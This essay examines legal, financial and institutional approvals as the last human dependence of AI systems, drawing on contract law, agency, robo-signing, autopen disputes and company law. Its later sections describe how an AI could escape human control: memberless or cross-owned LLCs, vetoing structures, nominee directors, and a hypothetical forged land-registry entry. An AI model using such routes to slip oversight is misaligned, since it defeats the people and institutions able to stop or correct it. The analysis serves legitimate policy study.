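# Legal, financial and institutional approvals as the last human dependence of AI systems

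## Human approval as a form of dependence

AI systems depend on people to build the data centres where they run, make the chips, keep the power stations going and repair what breaks. They also depend on people to sign the leases, open the bank accounts and issue the permits. Discussion of whether AI could ever do without humans tends to focus on the physical work, with good reason, since robots still cannot do a lot of it. Legal, financial and institutional approval is a less obvious kind of dependence. A machine may be able to fill in a planning application, but the application cannot proceed until a person who holds the right office approves it.

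Human approval matters because it might be the last thing AI systems need from people once machines have taken over everything else. People would then have leverage over AI systems through signatures and registers, but it is unclear how much. Institutions may be able to limit these systems substantially, since no business grows far without property, credit, electricity and suppliers, and somebody can refuse each of these. Or the limits may be weak, since one person willing to sign, or one amendment to a statute, might remove them.

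A *human touchpoint* is a step in a process that legally or practically requires a human to act. *Residual dependence* is whatever an AI system still needs from humans once machines do most of the work.

### Labour and permission

Driverless taxis from Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, can carry passengers across Atlanta but cannot shut their own doors. If a passenger leaves one open, the car stays where it is. Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, reported that a courier in Atlanta was offered $6.25 to accept the job of closing a Waymo door and another $5 for doing it, while drivers in Los Angeles reported as much as $24. This is *dependence on labour*, which means needing humans because no machine can do the task, and it would end if the cars had motorised doors.

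In September 2026, some Minneapolis city council members wanted to require driverless taxi companies to keep a human monitor in the driver's seat, citing safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Waymo's cars already drive in other cities with that seat empty. Under such a rule, the monitor would be there because the city would not accept the trip otherwise. This is *dependence on permission*, in which a machine could perform an act but others will not recognise it without human approval.

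The two kinds of dependence differ in what happens if the machine goes ahead without the human. The door stays open if there is no courier to close it, whereas the taxi still reaches the same address at the same time without the monitor, but there is trouble with the city afterwards.

In real cases, dependence on approval is often mixed with dependence on labour. A council member who doubts that the car drives safely thinks the monitor would do some useful work, and to that extent the dependence is on labour. The two were also mixed in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass highway patrol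 officers who were holding back traffic. The department needed only to add a restriction to the company's deployment permit, as Potter explained in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market, though the order covered only California. So a regulator can withdraw permission overnight, and the effects can reach well beyond its territory. But this regulator was reacting to bad driving, and better driving would presumably help change its mind.

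Labour is also easier to buy than permission. Waymo can pay about eleven dollars to have an open car door closed, but it cannot lawfully buy a permit from an official in the same way. However, a company can often pay for a *proxy*, a person or company that supplies the required name, signature or presence while someone or something else decides. A monitor who sits in a self-driving car is close to being a proxy.

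### If every human died

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has proposed a test for whether AI could do without people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, imagines that every human dies at once. AI is self-sufficient if the systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, could maintain themselves and keep making copies indefinitely. In a later conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra described the condition as needing no "cognitive or physical inputs from human labor". The machines would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the chips and repair the power lines. The test applies to what is actually in place, so AI fails if people still maintain the power stations by hand, even if a model could in principle direct robots to do it. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra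 guessed that AI still needs tens of millions of people. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when it might need none.

Approvals do not count as a dependence under the test. With everyone dead, there would be no registrar to reject a filing, no compliance officer to freeze an account and no planning department. A data centre that never had a building permit would run as well as one that did, but both would have a serious problem if no person or machine could replace a failed transformer.

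An AI population could therefore meet Cotra's standard and still be unable to open a bank account the day before the catastrophe. Conversely, a company run by an AI could hold every licence it needs and fail the test because no one would be left to repair a turbine. Institutional dependence exists only while humans run working institutions. If the courts have stopped sitting and the land registry has burned down, a refusal of approval may have little effect even though many people are alive.

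Approvals can still delay self-sufficient AI, even though they are not part of its definition. AI systems cannot do without people until the necessary factories and power plants exist, and for now the builders need permits, loans and grid connections. If a county refuses a power plant, the AI systems will not have that plant later, whether or not people are still alive.

Cotra also suggested weaker milestones, such as how many people a given AI population would still need and how skilled they would have to be. In one version, the AI directs a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thought the true figure would be far higher, since a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine. Cotra counts people because, once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. This matters more for permission than for labour, because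 the number of people needed for permission could be small from the start. Keeping a chip factory running takes a large staff with particular skills, but a form may need only one signature, from someone who understands very little of what the company does.

### Facts that hold because people accept them

Why should a signature matter at all, if the machine can do everything that the signature authorises? The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) gave the best-known answer. Searle, in *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, separated brute facts, which can exist without human institutions, from institutional facts, which cannot. That one stone is larger than another is a brute fact. That a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill is an institutional one. Searle had a rough test of his own, and it resembles Cotra's: would the thing exist if there had never been any conscious agents?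 Force and mass would, while money and property would not. (Cotra removes only the humans, which leaves open whether AI systems would keep money and registers among themselves. If they did, those registers would contain no human touchpoints.)

Institutional facts have the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is a thing, person or act, Y is a status, and C is the setting in which the status holds. For example, an inspector's signature on a certain form counts as approval to occupy a building in a particular county, while a neighbour's signature in the same ink does not. The status gives X a function that it could not perform through its physical make-up alone. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, compared a knife, which cuts because of its structure, with a banknote, which buys things because people accept it as money. The status also carries rights, duties and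 authorisations, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. A bank clerk who would happily open an account may still refuse because the rules forbid it.

These facts build on one another. Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* gives the example of a wedding, where certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract, and the contract as getting married. Business approvals build on one another in the same way. A filed form counts as creating a company, an officer's signature counts as the company's consent, and that consent, on the right document, counts as a purchase of land.

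Such facts begin with what Searle called a declaration, an utterance that makes something so by representing it as so. A chair adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. A declaration can also create a corporation without any prior object to receive the new status; in Searle's phrase, people create it "out of nothing". A legislature could in principle end a requirement for human permission in the same way, for example by declaring that companies no longer need a human director from a date set in the statute. Replacing human labour takes engineering, factories and time, because a legislature cannot make robots able to splice fibre-optic cable in a crawl space by declaring that they can.

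Searle held that institutional facts, and the powers attached to them, last only while people continue to recognise them. He explained the collapse of communism as large numbers of people withdrawing their acceptance. This also limits what a declaration can do. Even if a statute allows companies without human directors, such a company cannot open an account at a bank whose staff refuse to deal with it.

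In his exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), the philosopher Barry Smith argued that a trace on a bank's computer represents money but is not itself the money. A deed likewise records a property right that could exist without any paper. Smith imagined a murderer who hides the owner's body and falsifies the land register, so that everyone wrongly treats the murderer as the owner. Searle answered that people have preferred criteria for what counts as ownership, and that those criteria override a mistaken practice. He also accepted that a corporation may have no physical existence once someone has created it. An AI system that broke into a land registry and rewrote an entry would have a forged permission, which might work for years but could be challenged as soon as somebody noticed.

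Other critics doubt that collective acceptance matters so much. Han, in *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, argued that Searle had generalised from democratic societies and that collective acceptance does not explain how dictatorships survive. Searle did hold that a government needs a near-monopoly on armed violence to sustain money, property and other institutions, because some people will not accept them. Han's objection still applies in part to human approval of AI systems. If people obey a regulator mainly because it can send the police, then dependence on permission is only as strong as the enforcement behind it.

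Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala tried to combine constitutive rules with the idea of institutions as equilibria, patterns that each person follows because the others do. In their model of property, each of two players uses a piece of land if he occupied it first and keeps off if the other did. Searle replied in 2015 that these strategies contain no *right* to the land, which is the whole point of property. Whoever is correct about property, the equilibrium idea suggests another way for approvals to change. If banks turn away companies run by AI largely because other banks do, a new statute might have little effect for years, until a few large banks accepted these companies and the rest followed quickly.

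### A company that wants to build a data centre

An example makes these steps easier to follow. Suppose that an AI manages a company and decides that the company should build a 100-megawatt data centre, large enough for tens of thousands of AI chips. It can draft every document, compare every site and negotiate by e-mail. Its touchpoints, in rough order, are these:

1. *The company.* The AI needs a *legal person*, an entity that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Someone has to form the company and answer for it.
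2. *The land.* An owner has to agree to sell or lease, and a registry has to record the transfer.
3. *The money.* A bank has to accept the company as a customer. Law requires the bank to run a *know-your-customer check*, in which it identifies the customer and the people behind it, including any *beneficial owner*, the living human being who ultimately owns or controls the company.
4. *The permits.* Local officials have to approve the use of the land and the building, and inspectors have to pass the finished work.
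5. *The grid.* The utility has to take the project through *interconnection*, the process of study, contract and construction that joins a large user to the network.
6. *The chips.* A supplier with more orders than it can fill has to choose to sell to this customer.

A real developer would work on several of these steps at once and would probably ask about power before buying the land. The mix of permission and physical work also changes down the list. Forming a company takes almost nothing but permission. Interconnection begins with an approval, but crews then have to build a substation, and a chip supplier's consent is useless until a factory has made the chips.

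The data centre example can test the claim that the last human steps will be institutional. Even if all six approvals became automatic tomorrow, building the data centre would still require people. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many physical jobs, with a person doing the rest for a long time. If so, the need for human labour will outlast the need for human approval, and approvals are not the last dependence. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to close most of that gap, which would make approvals much more clearly the dependence that remains.

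The other claim is that the institutional steps could disappear suddenly, without a corresponding advance in AI capabilities. This could happen through a change in the law, a proxy who signs whatever the AI sends, or *delegation*, in which a human or a company gives an agent standing authority to act without seeking approval each time. The data-centre company's board could pass a resolution granting that authority in an afternoon. The bank, the county and the utility might not honour it, however, because each has its own rules about who can act for the company.

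## Signatures, contracts and delegated authority

The data-centre company's board can authorise its AI in an afternoon, but the resolution helps only if the law treats the AI's orders as the company's own. The law does so for ordinary commercial contracts, and American statutes have been clear about this since about 2000.

### How a machine's order binds a company

Suppose the AI needs 40 cooling pumps. It makes an offer by sending a supplier an order with the model, price and delivery date. The supplier's order system checks the stock and accepts by returning a confirmation. The companies have a contract even though nobody at either one has read the exchange, because courts judge agreement mainly by what each side communicated, not by what anyone privately thought.

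The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute for the American states, removed most of the doubt about whether programs can form contracts without a person's involvement. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the act, an *electronic agent* is a program that can act or respond without human review at the time. Section 14, as it appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two such agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

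A contract also needs parties, and neither program can be one, so the law must attribute the act to a person. Under UETA, if a company's computer automatically issues a purchase order when stock runs low, the order is the company's act, just as if an employee had typed it. The drafters reasoned that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. The human decision behind a purchase may therefore have come months earlier, when somebody switched the system on.

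Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (U.S. Code, 2011). An electronic signature can be a sound, a symbol or a process, but a person has to adopt it with the intent to sign, according to the statutory definition that OpenJurist reproduces.

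In July 2024, the United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template that countries can enact. Article 5 bars challenges to a contract based solely on the lack of review by a *natural person*, meaning a human being. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that can identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action is still attributed to the user if they did not know about it or its outcome was surprising.

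Under Article 8, which is optional, a company whose AI orders 40,000 pumps instead of 40 can refuse them if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A supplier with no reason to notice anything odd could still hold the company to the order.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its customer-service chatbot had given a passenger about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the case alongside that of an American entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices their software had quoted to customers.

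None of these laws requires anyone to deal with a machine. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to do business electronically, and under UNCITRAL's model law a supplier can still insist in its terms that a human approve each order. Private companies can therefore require human approval even where legislation does not. Their terms could also settle who is responsible for what a system does. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for businesses that contract by machine. The European Law Institute had not adopted it as of May 2026.

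### Why software is not a legal agent

Engineers call these programs agents, but in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for somebody else, the principal, under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position by doing so. The agent can be a human or a company. Kleinberger's agency-law textbook (2011) excludes machines and computer programs, even when they serve as intermediaries. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided calling such a system's output a "decision" because the word might imply a will.

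A company may find it harder to disown a contract made by its software than one signed by its broker. The textbook chapter *Relationships between Principal and Agent* describes a seller who hires a broker to find a buyer for some land at no less than $150,000. The broker finds someone willing to pay $160,000 and signs the contract of sale. The signature does not bind the seller, because the broker had authority to find a buyer but not to sign. A program has no legal authority of its own to exceed, so the person who uses it cannot use that defence and has to rely on the law of mistake or something like Article 8.

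An article in Communications of the ACM argued for treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, mainly to protect the people who use them and deal with them, since agency law already has well-developed rules for both. Desai and Riedl disagree because human agents follow the rules partly out of fear of being sued or fired, which software doesn't feel. They would rather treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design software to prevent.

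The tool rule requires a legal person at the end of every chain of automated acts, but that person can be a company. Contract law alone therefore does not guarantee that a living human is involved in a purchase. That requirement has to come from company law, which is why a Delaware draft law on AI-run companies has to address who signs for them.

If a copy of an AI system has no owner and is running on rented servers, the factors in UNCITRAL's guide might not point to any person, and there might be no valid contract. The seller in a small prepaid purchase may never find out or care, but a power company about to sign a ten-year supply agreement will want to know whom it can sue.

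### Documents that still need a person

Electronic-signature laws exclude some documents. The exceptions in the U.S. Code include wills, adoption and divorce papers, court documents, and certain notices with serious consequences, such as home foreclosure notices. The exclusion does not require these documents to be on paper. Other laws may allow electronic versions, and some states now accept electronic wills. But a will must still be the act of the person whose property it gives away, so an AI can draft a will but cannot make one.

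Our data-centre company will probably need notarised deeds and sworn statements. The signer of a notarised deed appears before a notary, in person or in many states by video, and the notary confirms who the signer is and that the signature is genuine. Both E-SIGN and UETA let the notary sign electronically, but neither removes the need for a notary.

A sworn statement, or affidavit, needs someone who can truthfully claim to know the facts and whom a court can punish for lying. An AI may compile a payment history more accurately than a clerk, but a court cannot imprison it for perjury. The AI therefore depends on a human mainly for permission, because the human adds accountability without necessarily adding accuracy.

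### Standing authority and how to withdraw it

Delegation replaces many decisions with one. The board might resolve that the company's AI system may buy cooling equipment from five named suppliers, up to $20,000 an order and $2 million a year, until the end of December. A *power of attorney* is a more formal version, a document in which one person appoints another to act for them. Outsiders such as banks often ask to see it. The appointee has to be a legal person, so the company would appoint an employee or another company, who could then use the AI to do the work.

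An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. It has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent is authorized. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* give both rules. A limit known only to the board and its agent therefore protects the company less than it may seem to. If a purchasing manager has ordered pumps for years and the board cuts the manager's spending limit to $5,000, a supplier who has not heard about the cut can probably still enforce a $15,000 order.

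Software allows stronger limits because it can block a forbidden payment, whereas a human employee who breaks a spending rule may lose the job only afterwards. Desai and Riedl point out that AI agents usually act through APIs, the interfaces by which one program sends requests to another, and that whoever runs the receiving server decides which requests it accepts. A payment server with a $20,000 limit can reject an order for $20,001.

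The effect on human labour is easy to calculate. Suppose a director spends 30 minutes reading and approving a mandate that covers 10,000 purchases:

30 minutes ÷ 10,000 purchases = 0.003 minutes per purchase, or 0.18 seconds.

If the director instead spent three minutes on each purchase, the total would be 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. The mandate removes 99.9 per cent of that work. If it covered a million purchases, the director's time per purchase would fall below two thousandths of a second. The director could still revoke the mandate, perhaps with one e-mail, however many purchases it covered, so human labour can fall almost to zero while the human veto remains.

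How much is the veto worth, though? A principal can usually withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, although breaking the promise may mean paying damages. With software the company can also cancel its passwords and payment credentials. But revocation only affects the future, and the contracts that the system has already made still bind the company. What matters is how many purchases go through before somebody notices a problem and acts:

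purchases beyond recall = purchases per day × days until revocation.

If the 10,000 purchases are spread evenly over a year, the system makes about 27 a day. A director who checks once a month could find about 820 bad purchases before stopping the rest. If the system makes all 10,000 in an hour, a director who reacts within ten minutes is too late to stop about 1,670 of them, and one who looks the next morning is too late to stop any.

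Checking for ten minutes a month would add two hours over the year and bring the human time to 0.9 seconds per purchase, five times as much as before but still almost nothing. A working veto requires somebody's attention at the right moments, and a machine can hold large orders for a day to allow time for objections. The company might skip these precautions anyway, because delays cost money and most checks will find nothing wrong.

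Some powers cannot be revoked by the principal who grants them. The usual example is a power over a borrower's property that a lender takes as security for a loan, because the security would be worthless if the borrower could cancel it. If the data-centre company gave a lender such a power, and the lender left its decisions to an AI, the company's directors would have signed away their veto in that area, though the lender's directors could still veto the AI's decisions.

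### Robo-signing

Under a standing mandate, nobody pretends to have looked at each purchase. In a foreclosure affidavit, somebody swears to have looked.

Many American states require a lender to go to court before taking a borrower's house. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit from an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan records. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, mortgage companies had far more foreclosures than they could handle carefully, and some set up teams to sign the affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who led such a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is about one a minute over 170 working hours. He also testified that he did not read most of what was in the affidavits and did not sign them in front of a notary, although the notary's stamp certified that he had.

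Employees at DocX, a company in Georgia that prepared mortgage documents, signed in other people's names, and the name "Linda Green" appeared in many different handwritings. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 over a scheme that put more than a million falsely signed and notarised documents into property records, and was sentenced to five years in prison.

The practice became known as robo-signing, although people did the signing. A human signer, notary and judge were all involved, and for several years the documents went through. Courts handling thousands of cases relied on the affidavits without questioning the people who had signed them. A borrower's lawyer in Maine finally showed that one of these affidavits had little value as evidence by putting Stephan under oath and asking how the signing worked.

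Attempts to undo the damage mostly involved money and paperwork. The Maine judge set aside the judgment against that borrower and ordered the lender's side to pay costs. Bank of America paused its foreclosures in October 2010, then began replacing the affidavits in 102,000 cases so that the same foreclosures could go ahead. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Borrowers who had lost their homes and filed claims got about $1,480 each, but the settlement did not return their homes. Courts could be tougher when the problem went beyond the signature. In January 2011, the highest court in Massachusetts voided two foreclosure sales because the banks could not show that they had held the mortgages at the time.

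The settlement also set new rules for affidavits. Signers had to have personal knowledge of the facts, and servicers could not pay them in ways that rewarded haste. Except in permitted electronic filings, signers had to sign by hand, without stamps or mechanical signatures. The authorities thus kept the human signature and made the rules for it stricter. An AI company that relied on a careless signer might be treated the same way, with large penalties and perhaps a prison sentence for the signer. But its signatures might be accepted for several years first, and it might keep most of what it had built by then.

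### The presidential autopen

An autopen is a machine that copies a person's signature with a real pen. In 2005, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the president could sign a bill by telling a subordinate to affix the presidential signature, for example with an autopen, because the law had long allowed people to sign by directing someone else to sign for them. It also concluded that the president could not delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama relied on this opinion in May 2011, when he had an autopen in Washington sign an extension of the Patriot Act while he was in France.

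The opinion separates the signature from the judgement behind it, which works well as long as nobody disputes that the judgement took place. Since 2025, Donald Trump has disputed that Joe Biden made the decisions behind pardons and other documents issued in Biden's name, and in June 2025 Trump ordered an investigation. Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself. In October, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee argued that autopen documents without a written record of Biden's consent were void, though a committee report cannot cancel a pardon. The Constitution does not require a president to sign a pardon by hand, so the legal question is mostly whether Biden made the decision.

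For some of the pardons and commutations, Biden's approval resembled a standing mandate. He told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that for the large groups, he had approved the criteria for choosing people, not every name. Staff then applied the criteria and ran the final documents through the autopen. Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of the grants, according to internal e-mails reported in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026). When a person approves only the criteria, mistakes they might have noticed by reading every name may not surface until others try to carry out the decision.

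Even a president has found the pardons hard to undo. Trump declared the autopen orders invalid on 2 December 2025. In *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?*, Green (2026), who considers the pardons unconstitutional, complained in June 2026 that nobody had gone back to prison and no court had ruled on the matter. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* reported that prosecutors had dropped a criminal inquiry because they found no legal basis for it, although FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) took a comment from the US attorney in charge as a sign that it was still open. *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* (Charles, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Trump expressed doubts about the autopen pardon of Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, but did not plan to challenge it.

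Robo-signing was exposed because a signer admitted under oath to not having read the documents. Biden, by contrast, has said he made the decisions himself. Without such an admission, an opponent has to prove from e-mails and staff testimony that no decision was made. Similarly, if software applies the signature of the director of an AI-run company and the director later stands by every document, outsiders would struggle to show that no human had considered them. The director would have good reason to stand by them, since admitting to not having considered them could mean personal liability.

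## Companies and property title

Contract law requires only that a company be responsible for a machine's orders, so whether the data-centre company needs any humans of its own depends on company law.

The AI needs the company. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that the law regards even an intelligent program as property, and that property cannot own anything. If a deed named the AI as the buyer of a field, the field would normally still belong to the seller.

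The AI can run a company that owns the field. The AI then controls the land without owning it, much as a hired manager controls a factory that belongs to shareholders. It can have the company build on the land, borrow against it or sell it. But the owners of an ordinary company could take control away from the AI, just as they can dismiss a manager. Some legal scholars have therefore asked what would happen if the owners left.

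### A company with no members

The American limited liability company, or LLC, is an unusually flexible kind of company. Its owners are its members, and they set most of its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a founder could use this freedom to put software in charge of an LLC and then leave. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, described four steps:

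1. The founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that run the software and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company then owns the software that runs it. The software need not be very intelligent, although Bayern noted that it should at least be able to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

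People often form one-member LLCs and give them property. The controversial step is the founder's departure, which leaves the software running a company with no members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern pointed out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this limit is a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove. The act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot alter, and this limit is not among them. New York's statute allows 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia lets an LLC begin without any members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

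The drafters had more ordinary companies in mind, such as the "shelf" LLCs that lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. Bayern argues that the wording also covers a company that never gets another member. Even if such a company did dissolve, it would remain a legal person while somebody sold its assets, paid its debts and finished its lawsuits, which can take years.

Bayern also proposed a structure in case a court required an LLC to have at least one member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, puts software in charge of both, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company's only member is then the other company. Corporation law has long restricted similar arrangements. In Delaware, a corporation cannot vote its own shares, even through a subsidiary that holds them, because directors could otherwise use the votes to keep themselves in office.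 LLC statutes usually contain no such rule. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, doubted that an LLC with no members would work but accepted that the two-company structure would.

A third arrangement keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagined an LLC with 1,000 members around the world, where any change needs the agreement of 990. Twenty members have accepted a small payment to vote against every change. At most 980 could agree, so nobody could overrule the software.

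### LoPucki's warning

Bayern saw few disadvantages in letting people experiment with such companies. LoPucki thought they would make AI much more dangerous, and expected the companies to do best in crime, where being impossible to arrest is an advantage.

Bayern had argued that software could already do nearly all of this with the help of "a single willing collaborator". LoPucki replied that the collaborator matters because almost any human will refuse to do some things, which limits what a company under human control will do. The police can threaten that human with prison, and friends and relatives can also apply pressure. Recruiting a human also takes time, whereas software can copy itself and form a company for the copy within hours. If a court revokes one company's charter, copies in other jurisdictions keep operating.

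LoPucki also explained why a company would suit an AI better than a false human identity. Business partners expect to meet the same person each time, but they are used to companies sending different employees. Posing as a human is also fraud from the start, whereas forming a company is legal.

Much of this is persuasive, but the company LoPucki described still relies on people, although it no longer has an insider with the power to stop it. It hires agents to open its bank accounts, meet its customers and appear in court, and any of them can refuse the work or be sent to prison. A court can also freeze its money and seize its buildings without working out who is in charge.

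LoPucki doubted that governments would close the gap, because they compete to sell company charters. In the mid-2000s, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from this business. A company can form in one state, operate in another and move its registration if the rules become stricter.

### Would a court allow it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, argued that courts would refuse to recognise a memberless LLC. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Scherer also thought the legislature had plainly expected humans to be in ultimate control, and that judges would reject a literal reading that led to such an absurd result.

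Bayern answered that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute also provides for periods without members. As for absurdity, lawyers once found one-owner companies strange too, but they are now common.

Bayern also replied that a challenge might come only after the robot's LLC had bought property. Suppose the LLC buys a house for $350,000 without disclosing who runs it, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is unclear what a judge should do. The seller has received the full price and can hardly get the house back as well. The neighbours may dislike living beside a robot, but it is hard to see what legal wrong they have suffered. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so the arrangement needs to succeed in only one state.

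In 2019, neither Bayern nor Scherer could cite a ruling on such a company. Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording, but the house is a convenient example because everyone was paid. If the robot's company had cheated its suppliers, they would be entitled to sue, and a judge would have good reason to look beyond the paperwork.

Uncertainty about the law can also stop a company long before any dispute reaches court. In a merger or a sale of major assets, the other side usually wants a letter from the company's lawyer confirming that the company properly authorised the deal. LoPucki worked out which documents an AI-run company could show its lawyer, but the lawyer still has to be willing to sign the letter. A bank lending several hundred million dollars for a data centre will probably ask for such a letter, and may insist on a company with human directors.

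### The people company law still requires

Corporations have stricter rules than LLCs. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Bayern therefore thought a corporation could not operate without humans. LoPucki noticed that the statute puts a board in charge of a corporation unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. He tested this exception by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing, but this is weaker evidence that the arrangement is valid than a court judgment upholding it would be.

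Somebody also has to sign and file the company's founding document, and Delaware allows another company to do this. The new company then needs a *registered agent* with an address in the state for receiving papers from courts and officials. The agent can also be a company, and many are. But Delaware requires each corporation and LLC to give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive messages, though this person needs no power over the company.

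*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) compared Britain, Germany and Switzerland and found that European law more often requires a human in charge. The table combines its findings with the Delaware rules.

| Type of business | Humans it must have | Room left for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Any director must be human | The certificate may be able to replace the board with an LLC |
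| Delaware LLC | A human contact for the registered agent | Members and managers can be companies |
| British company | At least one human director | The AI can do the work, but the director remains responsible |
| British limited liability partnership | None among its members | Both of the required two members can be companies |
| German GmbH | Human directors | Scholars dispute how long it can exist without members |
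| Swiss stock corporation | At least one human director | The AI can run the business if the director accepts the risk |
| Swiss foundation | Usually three or more human trustees | The AI can operate it under government supervision |

In Switzerland, a director who properly delegates work to human managers is liable only for choosing, instructing or supervising them badly. Bayern and colleagues warned that Swiss courts might not extend this protection to a director who delegates to software, and might treat the software's decisions as the director's own. They suggested that the shareholders could promise to cover the director's losses.

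These requirements are uneven even within Britain. A British company must have a human director, but a British partnership can have companies as both of its partners. Those companies may need human directors of their own, depending on where they are registered, so choosing a partnership may only move the requirement to another country.

As with affidavits, AI systems depend on humans here for permission. The law requires someone whom a court can question, fine or disqualify, and one person is often enough.

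### How land changes hands

Once the data-centre company exists, it can buy its site. In most of the United States, the seller signs a deed and acknowledges the signature before a notary. The county recorder then copies the deed into the public records. The buyer usually does not have to sign the deed or appear before anyone. The recorder checks that the deed is in the right form and that the fees and taxes are paid, but does not investigate who runs the company.

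Between seller and buyer, the deed itself transfers ownership, so the recorder does not normally decide who owns the land. Recording the deed protects the buyer if the seller later tries to sell the same land to someone else. In England, however, a sale of registered land takes full legal effect only when the land registry registers the new owner, so an official's refusal can hold up the transfer itself.

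An LLC on a deed attracts little attention. LoPucki cited newspaper findings that *shell companies*, which have no real business, bought about three-quarters of the Los Angeles homes that sold for more than $5 million over three years in the mid-2010s. A company that pays cash could therefore buy land with hardly any human involvement on its side, although the seller, the notary and the recorder's staff are still people.

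Borrowing against land or selling it requires a human to sign for the company before a notary. A lender will also want title insurance, which pays out if the ownership proves defective, and the insurer usually asks for proof that the signer has authority. For an LLC, that often means producing the operating agreement. Bayern was right that an LLC can keep this agreement private when it buys a house, but it may have to show it to get a mortgage. Developers usually borrow to build data centres, so in our example the question of who is in charge of the company would come up before construction started.

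### Nominees, trustees and front owners

If the law or a lender requires a human, the AI needs a proxy. The most common kind in company law is the *nominee director*, who sits on the board but follows someone else's instructions. Every director has a duty to act in the company's interests, whoever chose them, but LoPucki described how nominees sign contracts promising to follow instructions and to resign on request. Company records listed two nominees as directors of more than 4,000 companies each, which would leave someone working 2,000 hours a year with less than half an hour for each company.

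British law tries to reach the people behind a nominee through the idea of a *shadow director*, a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. Companies must disclose shadow directors. An AI is not a person, so it might fall outside the definition even if the directors routinely followed its instructions.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe one nominee in their book *Global Shell Games*. In December 2009, Thai forces in Bangkok seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. A New Zealand company, SP Trading, had hired the plane. Its only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland and apparently knew nothing about the weapons. A firm that set up companies for other people had paid Lu about fifteen dollars for each document she signed. A court convicted Lu of 74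 counts of giving a false address but soon released her. Investigators never identified the people behind the shipment.

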